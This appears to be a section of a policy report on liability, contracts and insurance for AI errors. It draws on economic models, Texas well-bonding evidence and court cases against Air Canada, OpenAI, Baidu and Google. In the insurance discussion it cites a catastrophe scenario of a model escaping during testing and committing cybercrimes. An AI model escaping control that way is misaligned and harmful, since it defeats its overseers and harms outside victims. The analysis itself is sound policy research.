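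They illustrate the price effect with an invented example in which a quarter of users do not know they are inattentive. A fully liable manufacturer that has built the more autonomous system earns a profit of 1 if it charges 32 and sells to everyone. It can earn 2 by charging 42, but then only the users who know they are inattentive buy it. The others go without a system that would have reduced the total cost of harm and human effort.

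Liability can also affect whether a professional consults an AI at all. Dai and Singh (2025) study how liability and insurance reimbursement influence doctors' use of clinical AI. In a 2023 version of their work, which Obidzinski and Oytana summarize, the doctor cares partly about the patient, and the AI's recommendation may affect whether a court finds her negligent. A recommendation could protect a doctor who follows it and count against one who overrides it. She might therefore avoid consulting the AI in a doubtful case, even where a second opinion would help the patient. Similarly, according to JOLT Digest, social workers who use predictive software are blamed if they override it and a tragedy follows, and also if they follow it and it discriminates.

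### Developers and deployers

Many AI services have a deployer between the developer and the user. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a market in which one developer sells to several competing deployers and only the deployers bear the cost of accidents. The developer can make the model safer for all of them by training it on more safety data, and each deployer can add training for its own service.

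The developer may do too little because it negotiates a fee with each deployer, and the deployer keeps part of the gain from the developer's work. Suppose the developer gets half of the gain through a subscription fee, and its data transfers only moderately well to the deployers' tasks (a value of 0.5 in the paper's formula). As long as the deployers still do some training of their own, the developer will use only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's total profit. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for more safety data, but separate negotiations don't produce that result.

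Making the developer share the deployers' liability would not solve this. This version of the model assumes that the two companies negotiate the fee and the deployer's safety work together, so if a law moved $1 of expected liability per answer from the deployer to the developer, the fee would rise by $1 and neither company would change its investment. Raising the total liability can increase investment if more training would prevent the accidents. If more training wouldn't prevent them, the added liability mainly makes the service less profitable, giving both companies less reason to invest.

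Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a more worrying conclusion about rules that apply only to deployers. In their model, the developer and deployer first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then brings the technology to some level of safety, which the deployer can raise. In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table gives the results of their formulas for an equal split of revenue.

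| Minimum safety required | Added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer invests in safety because the deployer won't make up for what the developer leaves out. With a minimum safety level of 0.49, the developer can invest nothing, because the deployer must reach the minimum by itself or give up its revenue. Final safety falls slightly, and nearly all of the deployer's profit disappears. A minimum of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

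Rules for both companies can make both better off. In the last row, each company would like to promise more safety if the other did the same, but without a rule the deployer would break its promise once the developer had invested. A rule makes the promises binding, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds instead that a minimum for deployers either has no effect or increases total investment. The paper attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and to the fact that their model doesn't represent competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the revenue shares first, so a developer that leaves all the work to the deployer still collects its share. In the *Market Incentives* model, the developer invests before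 negotiating, so it earns a lower fee if it leaves more work undone.

| Model | What the buyer knows about the AI | Other important assumption | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Chiara and colleagues | Baseline accuracy only, but she predicts the rest correctly | The developer can't charge directly for an improvement | Developer liability is better once the AI is good enough |
| Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) | How accuracy changes, but she overestimates it | The user's effort is invisible to courts | Sharing liability can help, but doesn't always |
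| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | The developer's investment | Companies negotiate fees after the developer invests | Splitting liability changes only the fees |
| Laufer and colleagues | The level of safety it receives | Companies agree on revenue shares before investing | A weak rule for deployers alone can reduce safety |

Each set of assumptions fits some buyers better than others. A large bank can measure a model's accuracy and negotiate the price, so a law that divided liability between the bank and its supplier might change little except that price. A small law firm usually can't do either, so it is closer to the expert in De Chiara and colleagues' model, where it matters a great deal whom the law holds liable.

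The case for having the developer do safety work is also stronger for training than for runtime checks, because training benefits every deployer at once. Who should run a check depends more on who has the necessary information. The developer may be the only one able to read the model's internal state or its token probabilities. The deployer is more likely to have the fare rules or the case database needed to check an answer. The professional knows the client's circumstances, which may never be entered into either company's software. A rule that made one of them do all the checking would leave the others' information unused.

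### How contracts divide the cost

The parties can also divide the cost of errors by contract, which may change or cancel the effect of a liability rule. Three kinds of contract term are especially relevant to runtime checking.

Business software contracts commonly limit what the supplier will pay, often to the fees from the previous 12 months. Suppose a law firm buys 100,000 answers a year for $10,000 from the legal research service in the earlier example, where one in every 1,000 wrong answers leads to a $39,000 payment. The firm should expect 2.2 such payments a year with the probe and 1.6 with five samples.

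A provider that had to cover them in full would save $23,400 a year by upgrading to five samples, for an extra $4,900 in computing. With the cap, it pays $10,000 for the first of these errors and nothing for the rest. The chance of at least one is about 89% with the probe and 80% with five samples, so the upgrade reduces its expected liability by only about $900. The provider will therefore keep the probe unless the firm pays for a better check.

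A liability cap reduces the provider's share of the harm and, once one error has used it up, removes any reason for the provider to prevent another. A separate cap for each error would preserve more of the incentive, even at the same expected cost to the provider.

Some AI developers warn that their models make mistakes and urge users to check the output. De Chiara and colleagues note that such disclaimers may release the developer from some legal responsibility. A contract that makes the customer responsible for verifying everything goes further and amounts to expert liability by agreement. It gives a professional a reason to check, but in their model it also leaves the developer with no reason to make accuracy improvements that the professional can't see.

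A contractual duty to check every answer, like a general warning, doesn't show customers which answers most need checking. They will probably skip some checks, and under the contract they will then bear the loss. A duty to check only flagged answers and specified types of content, such as citations and doses, would cost less and be easier to meet.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. In 2023 Microsoft offered one to commercial customers of its AI assistants, promising to defend them if copyright owners sued over the assistants' output and to pay any resulting judgments or settlements. The promise covered only customers who had used the guardrails and content filters built into the products. Microsoft thus agreed to pay for some errors in exchange for control over a safeguard against them.

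Microsoft's promise closely resembles the rule that makes the developer liable only if the expert checked, but it is easier to enforce because its condition concerns software settings, which leave records. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage customers to adopt an AI product and commit the developer to investing in prevention, since the developer will pay if prevention fails.

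The commitment covered copyright claims, not losses from false answers. A provider that made a similar promise for hallucinations could require the deployer to keep a runtime check on and to withhold or review any answer it flags. Buyers such as law firms could also use the price of the guarantee to compare providers' quality, even if they can't measure error rates themselves. If an error costs $10, a provider with a 2% error rate can cover its customers' losses for 20 cents per answer, while one with a 6% rate needs 60 cents.

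The provider would have to keep customers from ignoring errors that it pays for, perhaps by making them bear a small part of each loss. It would also need to define a hallucination precisely enough to settle claims. Copyright indemnities avoid much of this difficulty because they depend on a third party suing, whereas a customer could file a hallucination claim over any answer that disappointed it.

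De Chiara and colleagues doubt that contracts can fully replace a good liability rule, partly because checks are hard to verify and partly because the law often forbids companies to limit their product liability by agreement, as the new European directive does. Contracts also do little for those who never agreed to them, such as the Munich publishers.

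## Insurance and companies that cannot pay

Liability rules work only if whoever owes damages can pay them. A company with few assets can cause far more harm than it can pay for. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and it has less reason to check its AI's answers. Insurance can restore that reason or weaken it further, depending mainly on how the insurer sets the premium.

### A $20 million error and a $1 million company

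Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets sells clinics an assistant that recommends drug doses. One wrong dose, repeated to many patients, could cause $20 million of harm. The start-up can program simple limits on dose size and can also check every dose against a drug database. The figures in this example are invented.

| Check | Cost per year | Yearly chance of the $20 million error | Total cost to society | Start-up's own expected cost |
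|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Dose limits | $5,000 | 1% | $205,000 | **$15,000** |
| Dose limits and database | $60,000 | 0.6% | **$180,000** | $66,000 |

Even under strict liability, the start-up can't lose more than $1 million, so it treats a $20 million harm as a $1 million one. It buys the dose limits but not the database. Adding the database costs $55,000 and lowers the chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points, which is worthwhile only for a company with at least $13.75 million to lose.

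In Shavell's model, where p(x) is the probability of harm after spending x on precaution, a company whose assets A are smaller than the harm h adds precaution until −p′(x)A = 1, whereas society would want −p′(x)h = 1. He also notes a small effect in the other direction. Victims can't collect money the company has already spent on a check, so a company near bankruptcy gets its precautions at a discount. Here the discount on the full $60,000 is only about $360, because disaster is so unlikely.

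A negligence rule can preserve the incentive for companies with less money. If courts required the database and charged careless companies for all the harm, any company with more than $5.5 million would comply, since complying would end its liability. But if a careless company owed only for the errors the database would have prevented, the threshold would return to $13.75 million. A start-up with $1 million would ignore the requirement either way.

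Most everyday errors won't leave a company unable to pay, since almost any deployer can afford an occasional payment like the C$650.88 that Air Canada owed. The danger is a rare, large loss, which can include the total from a small error that the same system repeats to thousands of people.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, took $20 billion as roughly the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, but smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which in 2025 would probably have had to raise the money from investors.

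Small deployers are therefore the more common problem. One remedy is to make a richer company liable for their errors, as the European directive does when a developer supplies a defective component. A developer that had to pay for its customers' errors could require them to run a check, or refuse to supply them. Shavell also considers requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some small companies whose services are worth more than the harm they cause.

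### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on judgment-proof companies comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it so that it doesn't pollute groundwater or leak methane. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). In the late 1990s, a fifth of Texas operators had revenue below about $27,000 a year, which means many of them could not have paid to plug even one well.

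In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every drilling operator to post a bond, a guarantee that someone else will pay if the operator doesn't. Insurers set the price of each bond according to the operator's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). Operators had to comply when they renewed their annual licenses, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state assigned the renewal months, Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could measure the law's effects by comparing the output of operators that already had bonds with that of similar operators that didn't need them yet.

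Many small operators left the industry. The table gives the share that left each year, taken from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

| Operators | Year before | Year the rule took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Output among the smaller 80% of operators fell by about 5% when they became bonded. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

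After the rule, departing operators left behind about three unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, with no meaningful change among large operators. Well blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69% relative to the amount of drilling, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures cover the whole state, so they can't show which operators became safer.

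These results arose partly because some operators took more care and partly because some of the worst ones left the market. A similar requirement for AI deployers might reduce harmful errors partly by making small services close rather than add checks. These closures would be a gain only if the services were worth less than their full cost, or if safer ones replaced them.

Companies can also move risks to businesses that can't pay. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, nonproducing wells were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had not been sold, and those sold to small companies were especially unlikely to be plugged. Small buyers may run old wells more cheaply, but sellers may also be escaping the cost of plugging them. A large AI company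 could similarly leave its riskiest uses to deployers with little money.

### Premiums that reward checks and premiums that don't

The start-up has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover would pay victims up to $20 million, but without it the start-up would pay them at most $1 million. Most of the premium would therefore protect victims rather than the start-up, so the law or its customers would have to require it to buy cover. Some customers already do, and Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for developers that sell to large businesses.

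Suppose the clinics insist on full cover. The next table compares a premium equal to the expected harm with a flat premium of $200,000. It leaves out the insurer's overheads.

| Check | Premium tied to the check | Check plus that premium | Check plus flat premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $400,000 | **$200,000** |
| Dose limits | $200,000 | $205,000 | $205,000 |
| Dose limits and database | $120,000 | **$180,000** | $260,000 |

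If its premium depends on whether it runs the check, the start-up faces the same costs as society and buys the database. It pays a yearly premium that it might be able to afford, rather than risking a $20 million debt that it could never pay.

With the flat premium, the start-up runs no checks, although it would have used the dose limits if it had no insurance. The insurer would lose $200,000 a year on average. Doubling the premium would cover the loss but would not bring back the checks, because the start-up would still pay the same with or without them. Economists call this reduction in care moral hazard. Shavell concludes that when insurers can't observe care, compulsory insurance can make risks worse and banning liability insurance might be better.

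Insurers can leave part of the loss with the customer. If the start-up had to pay the first $1 million of any claim, it would go back to using the dose limits even with a flat premium. But this only restores the weak incentive it had without insurance. To get the start-up to buy the database, the insurer has to know whether the database is running.

Fuel tanks provide evidence on insurance pricing. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required American gas stations to show that they could pay for leaks from underground tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created programs that subsidized this insurance, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*. Such programs do not charge each station according to its own risk. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimated that one state's switch to private insurance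 cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to replace or close leak-prone tanks before they failed.

An AI insurer can't wait for claims to show which customers are careful. If a start-up has a 1% chance of disaster each year, an insurer with 500 such customers will see about five disasters a year, too few to judge any one of them. It has three other sources of information:

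- It can require a particular check and use the customer's logs to confirm that the check is on and that its threshold is sensible.
- It can have an auditor mark a sample of answers. With 1,000 random answers, the auditor could usually measure a 2% error rate to within about one percentage point.
- It can set the premium by the error rate it observes over time.

A required check is the easiest to enforce, but gives the customer no reason to do more. A premium based on the error rate rewards any improvement, including a better check the insurer hadn't heard of. But the overall error rate may reveal little about the risk of a single disastrous error, such as a wrong dose, so a medical insurer would probably need both the required check and the premium. It would also have to choose the audited questions itself, or customers could lower their error rates by adding easy ones.

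If an audit costs $10,000 and a small deployer's premium is $2,000, no insurer will pay for the audit. Small deployers are therefore likely to get standard premiums and a short questionnaire, even though they are the most likely to be unable to pay a court judgment.

### When insurers make companies safer

Trout asks when insurance reduces harm overall, despite moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but his conclusions don't all favor more insurance. In his framework, insurance can help only if something already keeps companies from taking enough care, such as limited assets or overconfident founders. Whether it does help depends on several conditions:

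- The customers are large businesses, because insurers put much less effort into reducing risk for consumers and small firms.
- The possible losses are so large that insurers can't afford to learn from claims.
- The law is clear and strict, so that preventing harm saves more money than legal maneuvering does.
- The insurer keeps enough of the benefit from its safety work. This is easier for a specialist, for one of a few large insurers, or for a mutual, which its customers own.

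Ordinary hallucinations meet few of these conditions. Trout's example of a small, frequent product accident is a consumer who suffers minor harm after following a model's faulty advice. He sees little room for insurers to improve safety there, because the provider already faces some pressure from customers and the need to protect its reputation. That pressure is weak when buyers can't see errors, but he thinks insurers can help with this too. An insurer that loses money when a product fails has a reason to test it honestly, so its certificate can give buyers more reliable evidence than the seller's own error rate. American car insurers jointly funded a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. AI insurers could similarly fund a shared test of error rates.

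Insurers can also save money without making anyone safer. Trout cites research finding that employers' insurers mostly coached them to avoid discrimination suits rather than to improve their workplaces. Other research found that insurers' efforts to limit liability after cyberattacks led companies to hire lawyers who hid damaging information. An AI insurer could likewise advise a deployer to add warnings and delete its logs. Insurers have more reason to give such advice under negligence than under strict liability, because evidence about the deployer's care can decide a negligence case.

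For frontier AI, Trout thinks insurance has the most potential in covering catastrophes that harm people outside the market, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. He doesn't expect insurers to realize that potential on their own, so he proposes legally requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized mutual insurer. He would not let a developer use an insurer it owns outright to meet the requirement. He thinks a broad requirement to insure routine errors would be worse.

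The proposal's main weakness is that nobody has good data on such catastrophes. Trout infers from nuclear, terrorism and cyber insurance that insurers can price risks they have identified but struggle to price those nobody has imagined. His proposal would also do little to encourage runtime checks on ordinary answers, which it deliberately leaves out.

### AI insurance in 2026

Older business policies often cover AI errors because they don't exclude them. Trout reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, including those from hallucinations. Courts also tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) lists cyber, technology and general liability policies among those that might pay.

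Insurers now have standard wording to remove some of this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose policy forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions to general liability policies for harm "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide for insurance agents, describes them. The insurer Berkley has a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work.

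| Error | Loss | Exclusion that could remove cover |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant recommends a harmful dose | Injury | Verisk's general or product form |
| A search summary links a publisher to scams | Reputation | Verisk's general form, or its form for personal and advertising injury |
| A research tool invents a case | Money | Berkley's |

Berkley's exclusion also applies when a customer fails to notice that someone else used AI to produce content. A law firm that never used AI itself could therefore lose cover if it missed an invented case in a document that a contractor drafted with AI.

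As described, these exclusions apply equally to a deployer that checks every answer and one that checks none. Their effect on incentives depends on the deployer's wealth. A large company that loses its cover has to pay for its own errors, so it has more reason to check. The dosing start-up again treats $20 million of harm as a $1 million loss, and injured patients lose the insurer that might have paid them.

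New insurers are selling some of the cover that other insurers are removing. Testudo, which planned to start selling through the Lloyd's of London market at the end of 2025, designed a policy for businesses that use other companies' AI. The policy covers financial losses that AI errors cause to third parties, so it could suit an airline with a rented chatbot. Testudo said it would not yet insure developers, or vendors that customize models for a specific use. A clinic might therefore be able to buy the policy even if the start-up that supplied its dosing assistant could not.

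Testudo also promised not to impose "invasive, time-consuming audits". This makes the policy easier to buy, but the insurer learns less about its customers' checks. The risk tools it advertised were monitoring of AI lawsuits and reports on a client's exposure, which help more with predicting claims than with catching wrong answers.

Munich Re and Armilla have also introduced generative AI cover, according to Big "I". One possible design is a performance policy, which pays when a model does worse than an agreed standard. The insurer has to measure the model's error rate to set that standard, so such a policy could encourage runtime checks more than ordinary liability cover does. But it can also weaken the deployer's incentive to reduce errors, because the insurer reimburses some of them. For example, if the earlier assistant has a 4% error rate and causes $10 of harm per error, and its deployer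 compensates every victim, a policy might pay the deployer $10 for each error above 2% of answers.

With the five-sample check, 10,000 answers cost the deployer $596 for the check and $1,600 for the 160 remaining errors, or $2,196 in total. Without the check, the deployer owes $4,000 for 400 errors but collects $2,000 from the insurer, so it saves $196 by switching the check off. The insurer can prevent this by making the check a condition of payment and using the logs to verify that it ran.

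It is still unclear how many companies these changes affect. Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately. In July 2026, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quoted a Verisk vice president who had helped write the exclusions and did not know how many insurers had adopted them. More insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, because broad exclusions could drive customers away.

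There is no good evidence yet that any of these policies has led a provider to run more checks. Insurers could produce such evidence by adding a checking requirement to each customer's policy when it came up for renewal. Researchers could then compare error rates between customers that had already renewed and those still on the old terms, much as Boomhower compared Texas drillers.

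## How courts have judged AI errors, and what companies changed

Providers and insurers have to guess how courts will treat AI errors. By late 2026, courts in Canada, the United States, China and Germany had ruled on false statements by AI systems. Only one company in the five cases below had to compensate a victim, and it paid C$650.88.

### Air Canada and OpenAI

Air Canada, as the deployer, paid after its chatbot misstated the bereavement fare rules to Jake Moffatt. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He found the airline negligent but did not specify what it should have done. The airline's website stated the correct policy, so comparing the chatbot's answer with that page would probably have caught the error.

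Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT wrongly answered that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman counts three separate reasons for the ruling.

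First, Riehl had not believed the answer. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up and that its information predated the lawsuit, and he worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Cason also wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccuracies, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate, but Cason replied that holding the company liable on that basis would amount to strict liability. Walters needed evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and he offered none. He also did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading".

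Third, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

The second reason matters most for runtime checks. Walters could have called an expert to testify that a particular check was available, what it cost and how often it would have flagged this answer. He didn't, so the case is little guide to whether leaving out such a check is careless. Goldman adds that relying on industry standards favors OpenAI, which is dominant enough to more or less set them, while smaller companies may struggle to keep up.

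The warnings may also carry less weight in other cases. Walters never saw them because he wasn't using ChatGPT, and they protected him only because the one person who read the accusation was unusually well placed to doubt it.

### Two Chinese cases

The Hangzhou Internet Court looked more closely at what the provider had done. In June 2025 a student asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave false information about a campus. When the student objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It admitted the error only after the student pasted in information from the university's website, and then suggested suing. The student sued the provider for 9,999 yuan.

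The court held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had never agreed to be bound by such statements. According to Song and Wu's (2026) report on the judgment, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, the court applied a fault rule because it classified the chatbot as a service, which excluded strict product liability. The new European directive, by contrast, treats software as a product. The judges thought that a general-purpose chatbot had no workable quality standard, that its provider could not adequately foresee or control its answers, and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

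The court then described three duties:

- The provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
- It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give an immediate warning in certain situations where users have a lot at stake.
- It must use the technical measures common in its industry to make answers more accurate.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, says in the same report that the first duty is to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault whenever prohibited content appears. The duty of accuracy requires only a reasonable effort.

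The court decided that the company's precautions were enough. The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat itself. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

Retrieval can prevent errors, but it is not a runtime check because it doesn't test the finished answer. Song and Wu mention no discussion of whether the company should also have compared the answer with the university's website, as the student eventually did manually. If courts require only what is common in the industry, a provider has little legal reason to add a check before its competitors do. Judge Hand refused to excuse the tugs for lacking radios merely because radios were not common in the industry.

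The student claimed to have missed a chance to apply and to have spent money verifying the information, but gave no evidence of either loss. Neither side appealed.

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, did better against the search company Baidu. In September 2024 he found an AI answer on Baidu stating that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. The answer linked to a judgment in an explosives case against someone else with the same name, according to NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026).

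Li complained through a lawyer's letter, phone hotlines and email before he sued. Baidu argued that nobody could have foreseen the error, that the law should protect providers of neutral technology, and that Li himself had asked in his search how long his sentence was. Li replied that he had only clicked a search that Baidu suggested.

The court found Baidu at fault because its system had combined the photograph with the false text. Li had asked for 150,000 yuan for lost working time, damages for distress, and an apology on Baidu's home page for eight months. He received a written apology but no money. The judges considered that the technology was new and that Baidu had since taken corrective steps, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). An appeal court upheld the decision.

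MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the ruling as holding providers accountable without imposing strict liability. China's Supreme People's Court has since made ordinary fault liability the default nationwide for harm involving AI, according to IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

Neither NetEase nor Legal Daily reports that the judges identified a check Baidu should have run. Legal Daily does summarize proposals by the legal scholars Zhang Linghan, Fang Huiying and others that platforms should verify claims about crimes against an authoritative database or several independent sources, and review everyday topics more lightly. Verifying claims about crimes could be affordable even if each check were expensive, because few answers accuse a named person of a crime.

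A check that only compared the answer with its source might have missed the error, because the court record did show that a man named Li Xiaoliang had gone to prison. The check also needed to establish whether he and the lawyer were the same person. Asking the question in several ways might have worked better. Around the same time, a search about the lawyer's release from prison produced the correct answer that he was still practicing law and that the talk of prison might be a mistake.

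### Google's summaries in Munich

The Munich judges said more than the others about what a provider could have checked. Their case concerned the two publishers that Google's AI Overviews had linked to scams. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of one publisher's online shop. The overview for that search opened with "Yes", followed by accusations, including that the business lured customers into subscriptions. The first source listed was a law firm's warning, which concerned a different business and did not mention the publishers.

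Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. German courts had given ordinary search engines this protection because a search engine can't reasonably verify every page it links to. On May 28, 2026, a Munich regional court refused to extend the protection to AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the text contained its own conclusions and claims that none of the linked pages made.

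That made Google responsible whether or not it had been careless. The judges still said that Google could at least have compared the overview with the web pages behind it, and that it had not done so even after the publishers complained. They added that Google had not shown that it checked the accusations in any way. Google's lawyers asserted that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but offered nothing to support this.

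Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the overview was a complete statement and contained no indication that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. A provider might respond by adding a warning to each summary, but the court also noted that people generally remain liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research.

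The comparison the judges had in mind would probably have caught this error, since the main source never named the publishers. A multi-sample check might well have missed it, because overviews from January 20 and January 26 used different words but the answer in both was "Yes". A third, from February 10, was similar in its main points.

The court ordered Google to stop making most of the statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers did not request damages in these proceedings and received none, so they bore any loss of business themselves. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. It told Xpert.Digital that it intended to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

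A Hamburg court had issued a similar injunction in September 2025 against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaign group.

Injunctions like these give a provider a strong reason to stop repeating particular statements about particular victims, which it can do with a simple filter. Checking every summary would also protect the next company, but the provider benefits from that only if it expects that company to sue.

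### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have been much quicker to make lawyers pay. In December 2025 a California appeals court ordered a Los Angeles lawyer to pay $7,500 over a brief that reportedly contained made-up quotations. The judges held him responsible for the brief's content whether or not he had used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025). California Courts Newsroom's *'Worst Example of Misconduct'* (2026) reports that another California panel upheld $6,000 in sanctions against a law firm's attorneys in June 2026.

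Courts can impose more than financial penalties. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts after finding fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The lawyer must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. The New York payment of nearly $39,000 was larger than any of these.

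Willison (2025) noted in *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw* that an online database of cases involving AI-invented citations grew from 116 on May 25, 2025, to 168 on July 3, or about nine a week. The total is certainly higher now, since courts were still imposing sanctions in 2026. In one of the 2025 cases, even the trial judge missed the invented citations and issued an order that relied on them, which an appeals court later overturned.

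These courts do identify a specific, affordable check, which is to read the cases before citing them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court called this a fundamental duty. It rejected the lawyer's excuse that he hadn't known AI could invent cases, according to a summary by TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors. Bloomberg Law's *California Appeals Court Blasts Lawyer for AI-Generated Quotes* (2025) reported that the judges published the opinion "as a warning".

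Checking citations is cheap compared with the penalty. Suppose looking up 20 citations takes half an hour and costs a lawyer $150. If the penalty is $7,500, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a sanction without it exceeds 2%. Lawyers who trust their software may think the chance is much lower, and a larger fine would do little to change the behavior of someone who doesn't know the risk exists.

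Sanctions do not directly pressure the companies that make the software, but they may influence which tools lawyers choose, if lawyers can tell which ones check citations. A Beijing court has similarly placed the duty to verify on people who publish AI output, according to MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case*.

### Whether courts asked about a missing check

| Case | Rule | What the court made of safeguards and warnings | Who bore the loss |
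|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Negligence | The airline took too little care, but the tribunal named no missing safeguard | The deployer |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Defamation, including negligence | Warnings helped OpenAI, and Walters offered no evidence of a missing procedure | Nobody (no actual damage) |
| Student in Hangzhou | Fault | Warnings and retrieval were enough | Any loss stayed with the student, who proved none |
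| Li v. Baidu | Fault | Technical limits were no excuse | Mostly Li, who got only an apology |
| Publishers v. Google | Injunction without fault | Google could have compared the text with its sources | The publishers, apart from most of the court costs |
| Lawyers with invented citations | Professional duty | The lawyer should have read the cases | The lawyer, and sometimes the client |

No court in the five cases against companies applied anything like the Hand test to a particular runtime check. The Munich court came closest by naming a check and finding it possible, but it did not ask what the check would cost per overview, how many errors it would catch or how many correct overviews it would block. The court didn't need to, because Google's liability did not depend on fault.

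The evidence is thin partly because the sums at stake are small. Measuring how often a check would have flagged an answer requires an expert, whose fee could easily exceed the C$650.88 that Moffatt recovered or the 9,999 yuan that the student wanted. A victim with a large loss would have more reason to pay for one.

In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai interprets recent Chinese, German and American cases as a sign that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations. The reasoning in the Nanjing and Munich cases supports this, but the remedies put much less pressure on providers, since neither court ordered the provider to compensate the victim. If victims who win recover nothing, a company's expected damages stay near zero however often it loses. Its remaining reasons to check for errors would then be legal fees, publicity and the threat of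 fines for repeating the same error.

Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG who advises AI companies, notes that Chinese providers have so far defended themselves successfully when they could show robust controls, repeated warnings and reasonable technical safeguards such as retrieval. She recommends keeping records of incidents and of each version of the warnings, which a company could do without testing any of its AI's answers.

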